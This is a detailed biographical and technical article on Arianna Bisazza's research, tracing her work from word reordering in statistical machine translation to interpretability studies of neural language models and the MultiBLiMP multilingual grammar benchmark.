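# Arianna Bisazza's career, from statistical machine translation to interpretability research at Groningen

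## Doctoral research on word order at FBK and Trento, 2008–2013

Arianna Bisazza is a computational linguist who leads a research group on language models at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. She began in statistical machine translation in Trento, in northern Italy, where she received her doctorate in 2013. She then went to Amsterdam and Leiden, and has worked in Groningen since 2019.

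The basic technology of her field changed during those years. Statistical machine translation, the leading approach until about 2015, estimates probabilities from texts paired with their translations and uses them to search for the most probable translation of a new sentence. It was usually phrase-based, which means that the system splits the source sentence into short word sequences (called "phrases" even if they aren't grammatical phrases), translates each one, and joins the results into a sentence. Neural machine translation does the whole job with one neural network, trained to turn source sentences into target sentences. Researchers can read parts of a phrase-based system, such as its table of phrase pairs, but a neural network has only a very large number of numerical weights. Interpretability is the study of how such a network arrives at its output.

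The earliest paper listed on *Arianna Bisazza*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is from 2008, written with Giuseppe Riccardi, Alessandro Moschitti and three others. It is about annotating transcripts of conversations to mark which words fill which roles around a verb. In 2009 she and Marcello Federico of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, published a paper on preparing Turkish words for translation into English. Turkish is morphologically rich, meaning its words take many forms, and most of those forms appear too rarely in the training data for a statistical system to learn each one separately.

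Federico also supervised her doctorate. She did the research in FBK's Human Language Technologies group, and the University of Trento awarded the degree in 2013 for her thesis, *Linguistically Motivated Reordering Modeling for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation* (Bisazza, 2013). Alongside her thesis, she worked on FBK's entries to a yearly evaluation of spoken-language translation from 2009 to 2012, and on adapting a translation system to a new style.

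### Why word order is hard for a phrase-based system

A phrase-based system produces the English sentence from left to right but can translate the source phrases in any order. It scores each candidate translation with a weighted sum of measures of how well the phrase pairs match, how fluent the English is, and how far the system has jumped around in the source. Scoring every order to find the best translation is impractical because n words have n! orders (479,001,600 for twelve words), and each order allows many wordings. Practical systems therefore rule out most orders in advance. The standard method is to set a distortion limit, which is the largest jump between source words that the system may make while translating.

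Bisazza and Federico (2015), in *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation*, illustrate the difficulty with a sentence from Arabic news. Arabic often puts the verb first. In Latin transliteration the sentence begins *jdd AlEAhl Almgrby Almlk mHmd AlsAds dEm -h*, word for word "renewed the-monarch the-Moroccan the-King Mohamed the-sixth support his". English needs "The Moroccan monarch King Mohamed VI renewed his support". Swapping "monarch" and "Moroccan" is easy because both words fit inside one phrase. To place the verb correctly, the system has to skip *jdd*, translate the five words of the subject, and then go back to *jdd*.

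How long is that jump? Bisazza and Federico (2012), in *Modified Distortion Matrices for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, define the cost of going from source position x to source position y as

|y − x − 1|

so that moving on to the next word costs nothing. The subject ends at position 6 and the verb stands at position 1, which gives |1 − 6 − 1| = 6. The onward jump from the verb to its object, at position 7, costs |7 − 1 − 1| = 5. With a limit of 5, the setting that had worked best for Arabic in the 2012 experiments, the correct order is out of reach before any scoring takes place.

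Raising the limit also causes errors. In a sentence of only eight words, going from 5 to 6 increases the number of permitted orders from about 9,000 to 22,000, and the scores are not accurate enough to reliably pick out the correct one. The system can still choose a wrong order when the correct one is permitted. Either way, the error affects the verb. In an earlier paper, *Chunk-based Verb Reordering in VSO Sentences for Arabic-English Statistical Machine Translation*, Bisazza and Federico (2010) give their baseline system's translation of the same sentence, which has lost its verb: "The Moroccan monarch King Mohamed VI his support to the French President".

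In her thesis, Bisazza argues both that the limits are too coarse and that the models that score reorderings do not distinguish good ones from bad ones well enough. In the two language pairs she chose, Arabic–English and German–English, most words move a short distance or not at all, and the long movements follow a few patterns, nearly all involving verbs. She therefore proposes three ways to permit long movements only where a verb probably has to move.

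Two measures recur in the results, both on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with human reference translations, and one misplaced verb hardly affects it. The Kendall Reordering Score measures only word order. It is 1 − √K, with a penalty for a mismatch in length, where K is the share of source-word pairs that the system has put in the opposite order to the reference. If a system ordered the twelve-word stretch from *jdd* to "the French President" correctly but left the verb in front, 5 of the 66 pairs would be wrong and the score would be about 72.

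### Chunk rules and word lattices

The first method, for Arabic to English, uses a tool to split the Arabic sentence into chunks, small groups averaging 1.6 words. A rule then moves each verb chunk one to six chunks to the right, alone or with the chunk that follows it, but never past the next verb. Chunking takes less work than a full grammatical analysis, but it does not identify where the subject ends, so the rule cannot determine the right move and generates all of them.

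Bisazza and Federico used the English translations of the training texts to choose the best move for each verb, then retrained the system on the rearranged Arabic. A new sentence has no translation to guide the choice, so they put all the candidates into a word lattice, a graph in which each path from start to finish is one possible order of the words. The original order has a weight of 1 and the alternatives 0.25. The system chooses a path while it translates, and can still move words short distances.

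The baseline was a phrase-based system built with Moses, an open-source toolkit, from 981,000 sentence pairs, with a distortion limit of 6. On a 2009 newswire test, BLEU rose from 48.13 to 48.53 with the rearranged training texts and to 48.96 with the lattices added. On the 2008 test it rose from 43.10 to 44.04. Better verb placement could have added little more there, since a system given the best verb positions, derived from the reference translation, reached only 44.36. About 85% of the verbs in the team's data did not need to move.

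The improved sentences are still rough. For example, "The Senator to support projects presented to the Senate" became "Senator noted his support projects presented to the Senate", which has a main verb but is still ungrammatical. Many other verbs stayed in the wrong place despite the lattice. The 2010 paper did not measure reordering or speed. In *Chunk-lattices for verb reordering in Arabic–English statistical machine translation*, Bisazza, Pighin and Federico (2012) trained a classifier to discard unlikely paths and reported gains of 1.06% in BLEU and 0.85% in the Kendall score.

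### Modified distortion matrices

A lattice has to repeat a word for every place it might go. The second method gives the system the same suggestions more efficiently. The jump costs form a table with one cell for each pair of source positions, filled in by the formula above. For every rearrangement the rules generate, the method finds the jumps that rearrangement requires and overwrites their cells with the lowest possible cost, 0 for a forward jump and 2 for a backward one. In the *jdd* sentence, the jump back to the verb would drop from 6 to 2 and the jump onward to the object from 5 to 0. The correct order is then allowed under a limit of 2, while all the other long jumps remain forbidden.

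Too many such shortcuts would defeat the purpose, and the Arabic rules produce an average of 22 rearrangements per sentence. Bisazza and Federico therefore ranked the candidates with a model of chunk sequences, trained on sentences rearranged into English-like order, and kept the best three for each place where a rule applied. This retained 77.2% of the needed reorderings in Arabic and 89.3% in German. The three German rules cover verbs at the end of subordinate clauses, infinitives, and split verbs such as *hat … eingeleitet* ("has … initiated"), whose halves can stand far apart. They resemble a set of rules that Bisazza, Federico and Christian Hardmeier used in 2010 to build word lattices.

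For Arabic, the baseline had a limit of 5 and already included a strong reordering model. On the 2008 test, BLEU rose from 44.5 to 44.8 and the Kendall score from 81.6 to 82.3. On the 2009 test, BLEU rose from 49.9 to 50.8 and the Kendall score from 84.1 to 84.7. Translating a hundred sentences took 1,072 seconds instead of 1,038. When the plain limit was raised to 8, translation took 1,470 seconds and the word order got worse.

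The German results look even better, but the shortcuts account for only part of the gain. Compared with a baseline with a limit of 10, the new system with a limit of 4 gained 0.4 and 0.5 BLEU and 1.6 and 1.7 points of Kendall score on two test sets, and cut the time from 629 to 357 seconds. Lowering the limit to 4 without shortcuts gives nearly all of the speedup and nearly all of the improvement in the overall Kendall score (67.3 on the first test, against 67.4 with shortcuts), but BLEU falls to 18.4. Adding the shortcuts raises BLEU to 19.2. It also raises the Kendall score from 66.9 to 68.4 on the sentences that need a long move.

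### Early pruning of reorderings

Both methods need new handwritten rules for every language pair, while the third learns from data. In *Dynamically Shaping the Reordering Search Space of Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, Bisazza and Federico (2013) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that one source word is translated immediately after another. It uses the two words, their neighbours, the words in between, and their parts of speech and chunks. They deliberately left out the length of the jump because long jumps are rare, and a model given the length learns to reject them.

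Each time the system is about to extend a partial translation, it allows jumps of up to 5 words as usual. It allows a jump of between 6 and 18 words only if the classifier ranks it among the top three options and gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the best one. The system discards all other jumps before the computationally intensive scoring begins.

The model is mediocre as a yes-or-no classifier: it finds 58.1% of the correct next words, and 70.6% of the words it picks are correct. It is far better at ranking words, which is what matters here. For long backward jumps, like those needed to reach a verb such as *jdd*, the correct word was among its top three in 68.0% of cases, compared with 18.9% when ranking by distance alone.

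On Arabic to English, the baseline had a limit of 8. BLEU barely changed on the 2009 test (50.6 to 50.9, a difference that could be due to chance), and the general Kendall score rose only from 84.7 to 84.9. A variant of the score that counts only verbs rose from 86.2 to 87.0, and from 84.8 to 86.2 on sentences whose verb precedes the subject. The time per word fell by 22%, from 87 to 68 milliseconds. Raising the limit to 18 without pruning took 164 milliseconds per word and lowered the Kendall score. The verb gains remained when the team trained the fluency model on more than fourteen times as much English text, which suggests that more data alone would not have solved the problem.

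### The comparison with tree-based translation

The main alternative to phrase-based translation at the time was tree-based translation, which builds a sentence out of nested blocks. Hierarchical systems, one form of this approach, learn rules with gaps. One rule might turn *jdd X* into *X renewed*, whatever the length of X, moving the verb past the whole subject in one step. From the same German–English texts, a hierarchical system extracted 1.2 billion rules, while a phrase-based system extracted 127 million phrase pairs.

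Bisazza and Federico (2013), in *Efficient solutions for word reordering in German-English phrase-based statistical machine translation*, ran the two kinds of system side by side. On the combined news tests of 2009 to 2011 they obtained these results:

| System | Longest jump or span (words) | BLEU | Kendall score | Kendall score, verbs only | Milliseconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 8 | 19.2 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 202 |
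| Phrase-based, higher limit | 18 | 18.2 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 408 |
| Phrase-based with early pruning | 18 | 19.5 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 142 |
| Hierarchical, short span | 10 | 20.1 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 406 |
| Hierarchical, long span | 20 | 20.0 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 706 |

With pruning, the phrase-based system is the fastest of the five and beats its baseline on every measure, but its translation quality is still slightly below that of the hierarchical systems. When the team let it keep four times as many partial translations, its Kendall score on the 2012 test rose above that of the long-span hierarchical system, and it took 554 milliseconds per word. The short-span hierarchical system was still slightly better on word order and faster, at 406 milliseconds per word.

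In the abstract of her thesis, Bisazza reports "comparable or higher reordering accuracies" at considerably greater speed. For German, "comparable" is fair, but whether the accuracy is higher depends on the setting. The comparison is also uneven, as Bisazza and Federico acknowledge, because they tuned the reordering of one system and left the other in its standard configuration.

Averages like these don't show what the method was for. One German test sentence has "could" near the beginning and "not reach" at the very end, with children, Helmand and Kandahar in between. Translating it correctly requires a forward jump of 12 and a backward jump of 14. Of the five systems, only the one with early pruning made both jumps, producing "they could not reach children". The other four produced "they were children".

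### The survey of word reordering

Bisazza was already at the University of Amsterdam when she and Federico finished their survey of the whole problem, which circulated from 2015 and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2016. By their count at least a tenth of all papers on statistical machine translation in 2014 dealt mainly with reordering. They first separate methods that reorder during translation from those that rearrange the sentence before or after it. The former divide again into tree-based systems and systems that treat the sentence as a string. For phrase-based translation, the main string-based kind, Bisazza and Federico distinguish four families of reordering model, and the verb *jdd* serves to tell them apart:

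- Phrase orientation models predict only whether the next phrase lies directly to the right of the last one, directly to the left, or elsewhere. For *jdd* the answer is "elsewhere", whether it is six words away or sixty.
- Jump models predict the direction and length of the jump, and tend to penalise long ones because they are rare.
- Source decoding sequence models predict which word comes next, here *jdd* after *AlsAds*. The classifier from the thesis belongs in this group.
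- Operation sequence models treat translating a word and jumping as steps in one sequence, and predict each step from those before it.

No single method was clearly best across language pairs, and developers mostly chose by laborious trial and error. Bisazza and Federico thought that grammar could help them choose faster. Using the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database covering more than 1,500 languages, they compared languages on 13 features of word order. Seven concern the clause, such as the place of the verb, and differences in these tend to move words a long way in translation. The other six concern the phrase, such as the place of the adjective, and differences in these cause short movements. Mixed cases are scored as one half.

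| Pair | Clause-level differences | Phrase-level differences | What had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.5 | 1.5 | Phrase-based |
| English–Arabic | 0.5 | 2.5 | Phrase-based overall, with errors on verbs |
| English–German | 1.5 | 0.5 | Tree-based systems and combinations |
| English–Chinese | 3.5 | 1 | Tree-based |
| English–Turkish | 5.5 | 1.5 | Tree-based, with quality still very low |
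| English–Japanese | 6 | 1.5 | Rearranging before or after translation |

The pattern is plausible, but the counts alone would mislead. French and Arabic have the same number of clause-level differences from English, but only Arabic has the verb-first sentences that were a major focus of the thesis. The survey therefore treats the counts as meaningful only together with the list of features behind them. Turkish is an even harder case because its rich word forms make it difficult to tell which errors come from word order.

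Bisazza and Federico thought a more basic question underlay the choice of method: whether translation needs grammatical structure. They reported that a growing part of the field believed it does. In 2016, the year the survey appeared in print, Bisazza and colleagues at FBK also published a comparison of phrase-based systems with neural ones, which worked without explicit syntax trees.

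## Amsterdam and Leiden, 2013–2019, and the change to neural translation

After her doctorate, Bisazza was a postdoctoral researcher with Christof Monz at the University of Amsterdam's Informatics Institute. She then became an assistant professor at the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science (LIACS), where, according to her Leiden staff page, she worked mainly on improving translation for difficult language pairs. The dates of both posts are approximate. She started in Amsterdam around 2013, when the first doctoral students she supervised with Monz began. She still gave Amsterdam as her affiliation in October 2016, had changed it to Leiden by March 2018, and was teaching in Groningen by the autumn of 2019. She has kept a link with Leiden through her collaboration with Tessa Verhoef on simulating how people learn and change languages.

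On the University of Groningen's *Teaching and Supervision* page, Bisazza lists three Amsterdam students she supervised with Monz: Marlies van der Wees (2013–2017), Ke Tran (2013–2018) and Marzieh Fadaee (2015–2020). Tran was first author of two of the papers described below. Fadaee finished after Bisazza moved to Groningen.

In September 2016 Bisazza received a Veni, a personal grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) for researchers soon after the doctorate. The month comes from a later University of Groningen announcement, *NWA-ORC awarded 1.9 million euros to Dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium*. Her two 2018 papers on what neural networks learn about grammar credit an NWO project, probably the Veni, that her 2016 papers do not mention. The same interest appears in *PHD POSITION, NATURAL LANGUAGE PROCESSING*, a Leiden advertisement for a doctoral student to work under her on understanding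 neural language models, building models that use syntax, and neural translation for morphologically rich languages.

### From neural components to neural translation

At Amsterdam, Bisazza at first kept the statistical system and added to it. A system translating "house" into a morphologically rich language such as Russian has to choose among several forms of the noun, often using information from outside the short phrase it is translating. In 2014 she was working on a neural network that predicted word translations to help a statistical system choose words, while the statistical system still searched for the best sentence.

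In March 2018, Bisazza gave a keynote to the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas, titled *Unveiling the Linguistic Weaknesses of Neural Machine Translation*. According to her slides, she had been working on word reordering for five years when researchers in Montreal put their first neural translation demo online. Her example is "The Budapest Prosecutor's Office has initiated an investigation on the accident." The German translation on the slide is *Die Budapester Staatsanwaltschaft hat ihre Ermittlungen zum Vorfall eingeleitet*. Both halves of the split verb *hat … eingeleitet* are in the right place, with four words between them. Bisazza had written reordering rules for this kind of verb in Trento, but the demo had no reordering rules and no distortion limit.

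On the next slide, she wrote that her "interests suddenly switched" to finding out what neural models do well and badly. She also thought the field was repeating itself. Between about 2005 and 2013, researchers had added grammatical information to statistical systems that originally had none. By 2017 they were adding much the same information, including word segmentation and syntax trees, to neural systems without knowing whether the networks needed it.

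Researchers could often predict the older systems' failures from their design. A system with a distortion limit of 5 cannot make a jump of 6, however much text it trains on. A neural network could potentially learn almost anything, so researchers can infer much less about its limits from its design and have to test what it has learned.

### Neural and phrase-based translation compared, 2016

The first such test, *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016), compared the errors of four systems that had translated English TED talks into German for a 2015 evaluation campaign. One was a neural system from Stanford, and the other three were a standard phrase-based system, a hierarchical one, and one that combined phrase-based and syntax-based translation. All three used some form of grammatical analysis and had between 854 million and 3.1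 billion words of additional single-language text. The neural system had only paired texts, about 120 million words.

Professional translators had already post-edited the output, correcting it with as few changes as possible. Post-editing shows errors more directly than BLEU does because the corrected text stays close to what the system wrote. Each of the five translators corrected 120 of the 600 test sentences for every system, so a strict or lenient translator affected all the systems equally.

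The team counted the insertions, deletions, replacements and moves per 100 words. They compared each system's output first with the correction of that output, and then with whichever available correction was closest.

| System | BLEU | Edits, own correction | Edits, closest correction | Moves needed | Kendall score | Misplaced verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase- and syntax-based | 25.3 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 354 | 84.6 | 116 |
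| Hierarchical | 24.6 | 29.9 | 23.4 | 415 | 84.3 | 133 |
| Standard phrase-based | 25.8 | 29.0 | 22.7 | 398 | 84.5 | 155 |
| Neural | 31.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 173 | 88.3 | 35 |

The main result was a 26% reduction in post-editing effort, from 21.8 edits to 16.2. Measured against each system's own corrected output, the reduction was about 25%, so the choice of measure mattered little. The neural system needed about half as many word moves as its closest competitor and misplaced 70% fewer verbs. Counting moves misses any word that the translator both moved and changed, so the team also computed the Kendall score, which again favored the neural system.

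One of the test sentences begins "in this experiment, individuals were shown hundreds of hours of YouTube videos". In German, *wurden* ("were") goes early in the clause and *gezeigt* ("shown") goes at the end. The hierarchical system put the two words together in the middle. The neural system placed both correctly, and the translator left the neural system's sentence unchanged.

To find errors in word forms, the team compared each output with its correction twice, once using the words as written and once using their dictionary forms. Edits that disappear in the second comparison come from wrong endings. They made up 13.7% of the neural system's edits and 16.9% of the best competitor's. The paper's figure of 19% fewer morphology errors comes from comparing these shares. The difference is larger when counted per 100 words, with 3.0 such edits for the neural system and 4.6 for the competitor.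 Errors in word choice fell by 17%.

The neural system was best at every sentence length, but its score worsened by 15.4% between sentences of 26–35 words and longer ones, compared with an average of 7.9% for the other three systems. It was also only slightly better at placing the German *nicht* ("not"), with 10 errors against 12. The correct position can depend on meaning rather than grammar. For example, "That just did not work for systematic reasons" can mean that it failed for systematic reasons or that it worked for other reasons. The neural system's translation had the second meaning, and the translator changed it to the first.

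The study covers one neural system, one language pair and one kind of text. Translated TED talks follow the structure of the English captions, so they probably need less reordering than written documents. The gap in verb placement is still too large for those choices to explain, and it concerns the problem Bisazza had worked on in Trento. The team described neural translation as "very close to solving" long-range verb reordering between English and German, but could not learn how it did so by counting errors.

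### The Recurrent Memory Network and what attention shows

Most neural translation systems then were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, each time updating a vector, a list of numbers that summarises everything it has read so far. The usual type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds. Nobody can tell by looking at the vector which earlier words matter for the next prediction.

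Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2016), in *Recurrent Memory Networks for Language Modeling*, tried to make this visible. They worked with language models, which predict the next word of a text, and added a "memory block" that gives the LSTM a second look at the last 15 words. The block assigns each of those words an attention weight:

pᵢ = exp((mᵢ + tᵢ) · h) / Σⱼ exp((mⱼ + tⱼ) · h)

Here h is the LSTM's current vector, mᵢ is a vector for word i, and tᵢ is a vector for its position. The better the word and position match h, the larger the weight. The weights add up to 1. The block uses them to average a second set of word vectors:

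s = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₁₅c₁₅

A gate then mixes s with h, and the network predicts from the mixture. The network learns all of these vectors during training, without grammatical annotation.

The team measured prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On German the best version reached 118.6, against 125.1 for the best plain LSTM. On Italian the figures were 88.9 and 105.9. The network also set a record of 69.2% on a test of choosing which of five words fills a gap in a sentence from a Sherlock Holmes novel. The previous best was 58.9%, and people score 91%. Part of the gain came from using a larger network. At the same size as the LSTM baseline, which scored 56.0%, it scored 64.3%.

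Most of the attention went to the latest word, but some went to much earlier words. German has separable verbs such as *abhängen* ("to depend"), which can split, with *hängt* early in the clause and *ab* at the end. In one test sentence, the network predicted *ab* correctly while giving most weight to *hängt*, seven words earlier. The team parsed the test sentences automatically and found long-distance attention in several other grammatical relations, such as that between an auxiliary verb and its participle.

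To test whether the network had learned grammar or only which words often occur together, the team checked how often each pair of words more than six positions apart had occurred in the training text. Frequency did not rise or fall steadily with distance, and they concluded that the network does more than memorise common pairs. This is weak evidence, because at every distance the average pair had occurred between 24 and 87 times, which is often enough for the network to memorise it.

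In 2016 Tran and colleagues suggested that the network captures the structure of text "to a large extent". In her keynote two years later, Bisazza interpreted the same experiment more cautiously. She said the network clearly captures words that occur together, but captures syntax "only to a limited extent", mostly in German separable verbs.

The network's design explains why attention weights are compatible with both readings. A weight measures one word's share of the average s, but the word's effect on the prediction also depends on the gate, which can let through a lot of s or almost none. The LSTM has also already read all 15 words, so h may contain what the network needs. Tran and colleagues suggested this explanation for the many cases in which attention was spread evenly. A high weight on *hängt* fits a grammatical rule and a memorised pair equally well. Attention weights are therefore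 useful for finding examples to examine, but determining what the network has learned requires a test in which grammar and simple association lead to different answers.

### Recurrence and hierarchical structure

Subject–verb agreement is such a test. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A network that relies on the nearest noun will choose "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. To get these sentences right consistently, a network has to track how the words group into larger units, which is what hierarchical structure means here.

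The question had become more pressing because of the Transformer, a 2017 design that uses attention instead of recurrence. A Transformer can reach any earlier word in one step, while an LSTM has to carry information about that word through every later update. Even so, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) found in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* that LSTMs did better than Transformers when the subject and verb were far apart.

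They trained both kinds of network in two ways, either to predict the next word or to predict directly whether the verb would be singular or plural. Both did well, but the LSTM was consistently slightly better. Its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors between them. They suggested that an LSTM has to learn structure better because it must compress everything into one vector, but they did not test this.

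They also looked at the Transformer's attention heads, the several attention mechanisms in each layer. When the Transformer chose the right number for the verb, some heads in the upper layers often gave the subject the most weight, though less often as the distance between subject and verb grew. The team found the exact role of individual heads hard to interpret.

The second task used an artificial language of six letters and the operators "and", "or" and "not". The network was given two formulas, such as *d or f* and *f and a*, and had to classify which of seven logical relations held between them. Models that ignored word order got less than 59% right, so the task requires structure. When the training data included formulas with up to 12 operators, the LSTM and the Transformer performed about equally well. When the team trained them on formulas with at most six operators, the LSTM did better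 both on formulas of that length and on longer ones.

The perplexity results depended on the details of training. In the draft that Bisazza showed in her keynote, the Transformer had a lower perplexity than the LSTM (71.39 against 75.17) but did worse on agreement, which suggested it might be better at other aspects of language. For the published version, the team searched more widely for good settings, and the LSTM then had the lower perplexity (67.06 against 69.14). The LSTM still did better on agreement.

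Tran and colleagues concluded that recurrence matters for tasks that depend on hierarchical structure, but acknowledged that Transformers translate as well as LSTMs or better. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) proposes a possible reason, which is that Transformers are good at extracting meaning. It tests this by comparing how models handle grammatical agreement with how they choose between different senses of a word.

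In the keynote Bisazza had gone further than the published paper, citing earlier work on the agreement test to say that LSTMs learn long-distance syntax only when researchers train them on it explicitly. Her own team's results fit poorly with that, since their LSTM did better on agreement after learning to predict words than after learning to predict the verb's number. A few months later, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues showed in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018) that ordinary LSTM language models do learn long-distance agreement if they are large enough. Transformers later replaced LSTMs in most language technology, and much larger transformers handle ordinary English agreement well, so her team's 2018 comparison is best read as a result about small networks with limited training.

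### The Lazy Encoder

Bisazza returned to translation and word forms in her other 2018 study. A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the translation from them. In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) examined which grammatical features of French words the encoder represents, and whether that depends on the target language. Clara Tump was by then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, but the two had done part of the work together in Amsterdam.

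They trained three LSTM systems, from French into Italian, German and English, on the same 1.3 million French sentences from the European Parliament. They then trained a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors for French words to predict one feature at a time, either the number or gender of nouns and adjectives or the tense of verbs. If the classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer, the vectors contain information about the feature.

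This method can mislead because the classifier can memorise the label of any word that appears in both the training and the test data. Memorisation is possible because the encoder starts by giving each word a fixed vector, called an embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. Bisazza and Tump demonstrated the problem by assigning a meaningless label to a random half of the vocabulary. A simple classifier predicted which words had the label with 86% accuracy, and a more powerful one with 98%. To prevent memorisation, they split the vocabulary so that no test word had appeared in training, and averaged the results over five random splits.

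With this precaution, the embeddings did no better than guessing on any of the three features, even for frequent words. The vectors from the encoder's last recurrent layer, which depend on the rest of the sentence, did better on all three. The encoder evidently computed the features from context instead of storing them with each word. This surprised Bisazza and Tump, because earlier research had found such information in the embeddings of networks trained on a single language.

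Number was the easiest feature to predict and gender the hardest. Only the accuracy for gender clearly depended on the target language. It was highest for Italian, where a noun's gender often matches the French. It was lower for German, where the genders often differ (*la pomme*, "the apple", is feminine, but *der Apfel* is masculine), and lowest for English, which hardly marks gender.

Italian is also closely related to French, which might explain the result by itself. To separate the two explanations, Bisazza and Tump replaced every gender-marked Italian word with its masculine form and trained the system again. The BLEU score rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2, probably because the vocabulary was smaller. But the classifier became much worse at predicting French gender, so most of Italian's advantage had come from its gender marking. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the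 team changed what the system had to produce and saw the encoder's vectors change as a result. A classifier alone can show that the vectors contain information, but not that the system uses it.

The "lazy" in the title refers to the encoder's tendency to learn grammatical features mainly when they carry over directly into the translation. This finding partly contradicts *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), in which Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues reported that an encoder learns the source language's word forms better when translating into an easier language. Bisazza and Tump pointed out that those differences were very small and that the earlier study had predicted all the features together. The tendency they found depends partly on what the system has to do. When they trained one system to translate into all three languages, accuracy on gender rose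 from an average of 0.68 to 0.77 and the target language mattered less.

Bisazza had presented an early version of these results in her keynote, which she ended by asking for more interpretable models, both to make the technology reliable and to find its limits. She did not want to leave this work to machine learning researchers, and argued that her own field should ask linguistic questions such as what makes a model of language interpretable. She proposed more qualitative evaluation and more test sets that, like those for agreement, a model can pass only if it has a specific linguistic skill. Existing grammatical parsers could help build such tests for the many phenomena and languages that had none yet.

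## Posts, grants and research group at Groningen since 2019

By the autumn of 2019 Bisazza had moved from Leiden's computer science institute to the University of Groningen's Faculty of Arts, where she joined the Center for Language and Cognition Groningen (CLCG). According to the university's list of her courses, she first taught programming and a bachelor's thesis class. She added an introduction to neural networks in 2020, and machine translation and natural language processing in 2022.

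Bisazza was still an assistant professor in April 2022. She had become an associate professor by May 2024, the date of *Training language computers like children learn a language*, a University of Groningen video about her research. Her university staff page, *A. (Arianna) Bisazza, PhD*, also lists her as an associate professor.

### Two consortium grants and a Vidi

Bisazza has had a part in three large NWO grants at Groningen, but only the third is her own. The first came in December 2020 and funded InDeep, a project that studies how to make neural networks for language, speech and music easier to explain. Jelle Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam led the project, though the University of Groningen's announcement names Bisazza in its headline, *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020). Five universities and a dozen other organisations took part,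 including the telecom company KPN, the music service Chordify and the AI company Hugging Face. InDeep partly funded Bisazza's interpretability research and some of her work on language change.

The second grant, €4.6 million in April 2022, went to LESSEN, a consortium led by Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam. LESSEN works on chatbots for languages and purposes with little training data and computing power. Its partners include the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, the insurer Achmea and the Dutch national police, and the companies supply real customer-service problems. In the University of Groningen's *Consortium investigates the development of chat technology* (2022), Bisazza explained that a good translation is not enough to adapt a chatbot to another language, because cultures also differ in how people hold a conversation.

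In June 2023, NWO awarded Bisazza a Vidi grant for her project "Polyglot Machines: Human-like Learning of Morphologically Rich Languages". The personal grant provides up to €800,000 for five years of research and a group of her own. NWO funded 97 of the 551 proposals in that round, about 18%, according to the University of Groningen's *Six UG and UMCG researchers awarded Vidi grant* (2023).

It returns to the problem of rare word forms, which she worked on for Turkish in 2009. A model needs a lot of text to learn such forms, and few languages have that much. Yet children learn Turkish or Russian about as quickly as other children learn English, and from far less language than a neural network needs. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how the models learn, not from the languages themselves.

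The project's main idea is therefore to train models on sentences like those adults speak to children. The University of Groningen's *PhD in Low-Resource Natural Language Processing & Computational Modeling* (2024), an advertisement for a doctoral student, lists other methods: inventing small artificial languages so that researchers can vary one property at a time, finding better ways to split words into pieces, ordering the training material as a child might meet it, and using existing dictionaries.

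### MultiBLiMP, a grammar test for 101 languages

In her 2018 keynote, Bisazza asked for more tests like the one for subject–verb agreement, especially in languages that had none. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used Vidi funding to build *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a test of this kind for 101 languages. It consists of minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The boy walks" and "The boy walk". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

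Writing such pairs by hand for so many languages would be impractical, so the team took real sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which annotators have marked the grammar of each sentence. Their program finds a subject and its verb, then looks up a form of the verb with the wrong number, person or gender.

The hard part is making sure that the new sentence really is wrong. In Turkish, "the boys are walking" can be *oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. A model that prefers the second has made no mistake. The team therefore estimated from the annotated sentences, for each feature value x and each word order,

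P(verb has x | subject has x, word order)

When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish. The team discarded patterns whose probability was significantly below 90%, which excludes the Turkish plural. They kept patterns with too little data to decide, and 14 of the 101 languages have only such patterns. Keeping these widens the coverage, but some of the "wrong" sentences in those languages may be acceptable. The team could do only spot checks.

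They then took at most 100 pairs for each pattern, favouring rare words and difficult sentences, which reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321. They tested 42 models, most of them multilingual, and compared them with Goldfish, a set of small models that each learned a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. These are some of the scores, in percent, with languages grouped by how common they are on the web:

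| Model | Rarest 60% of languages | Middle 30% | Most common 10% | All 101 | The 70 Goldfish languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Goldfish, 125 million each | – | – | – | – | 93.8 |

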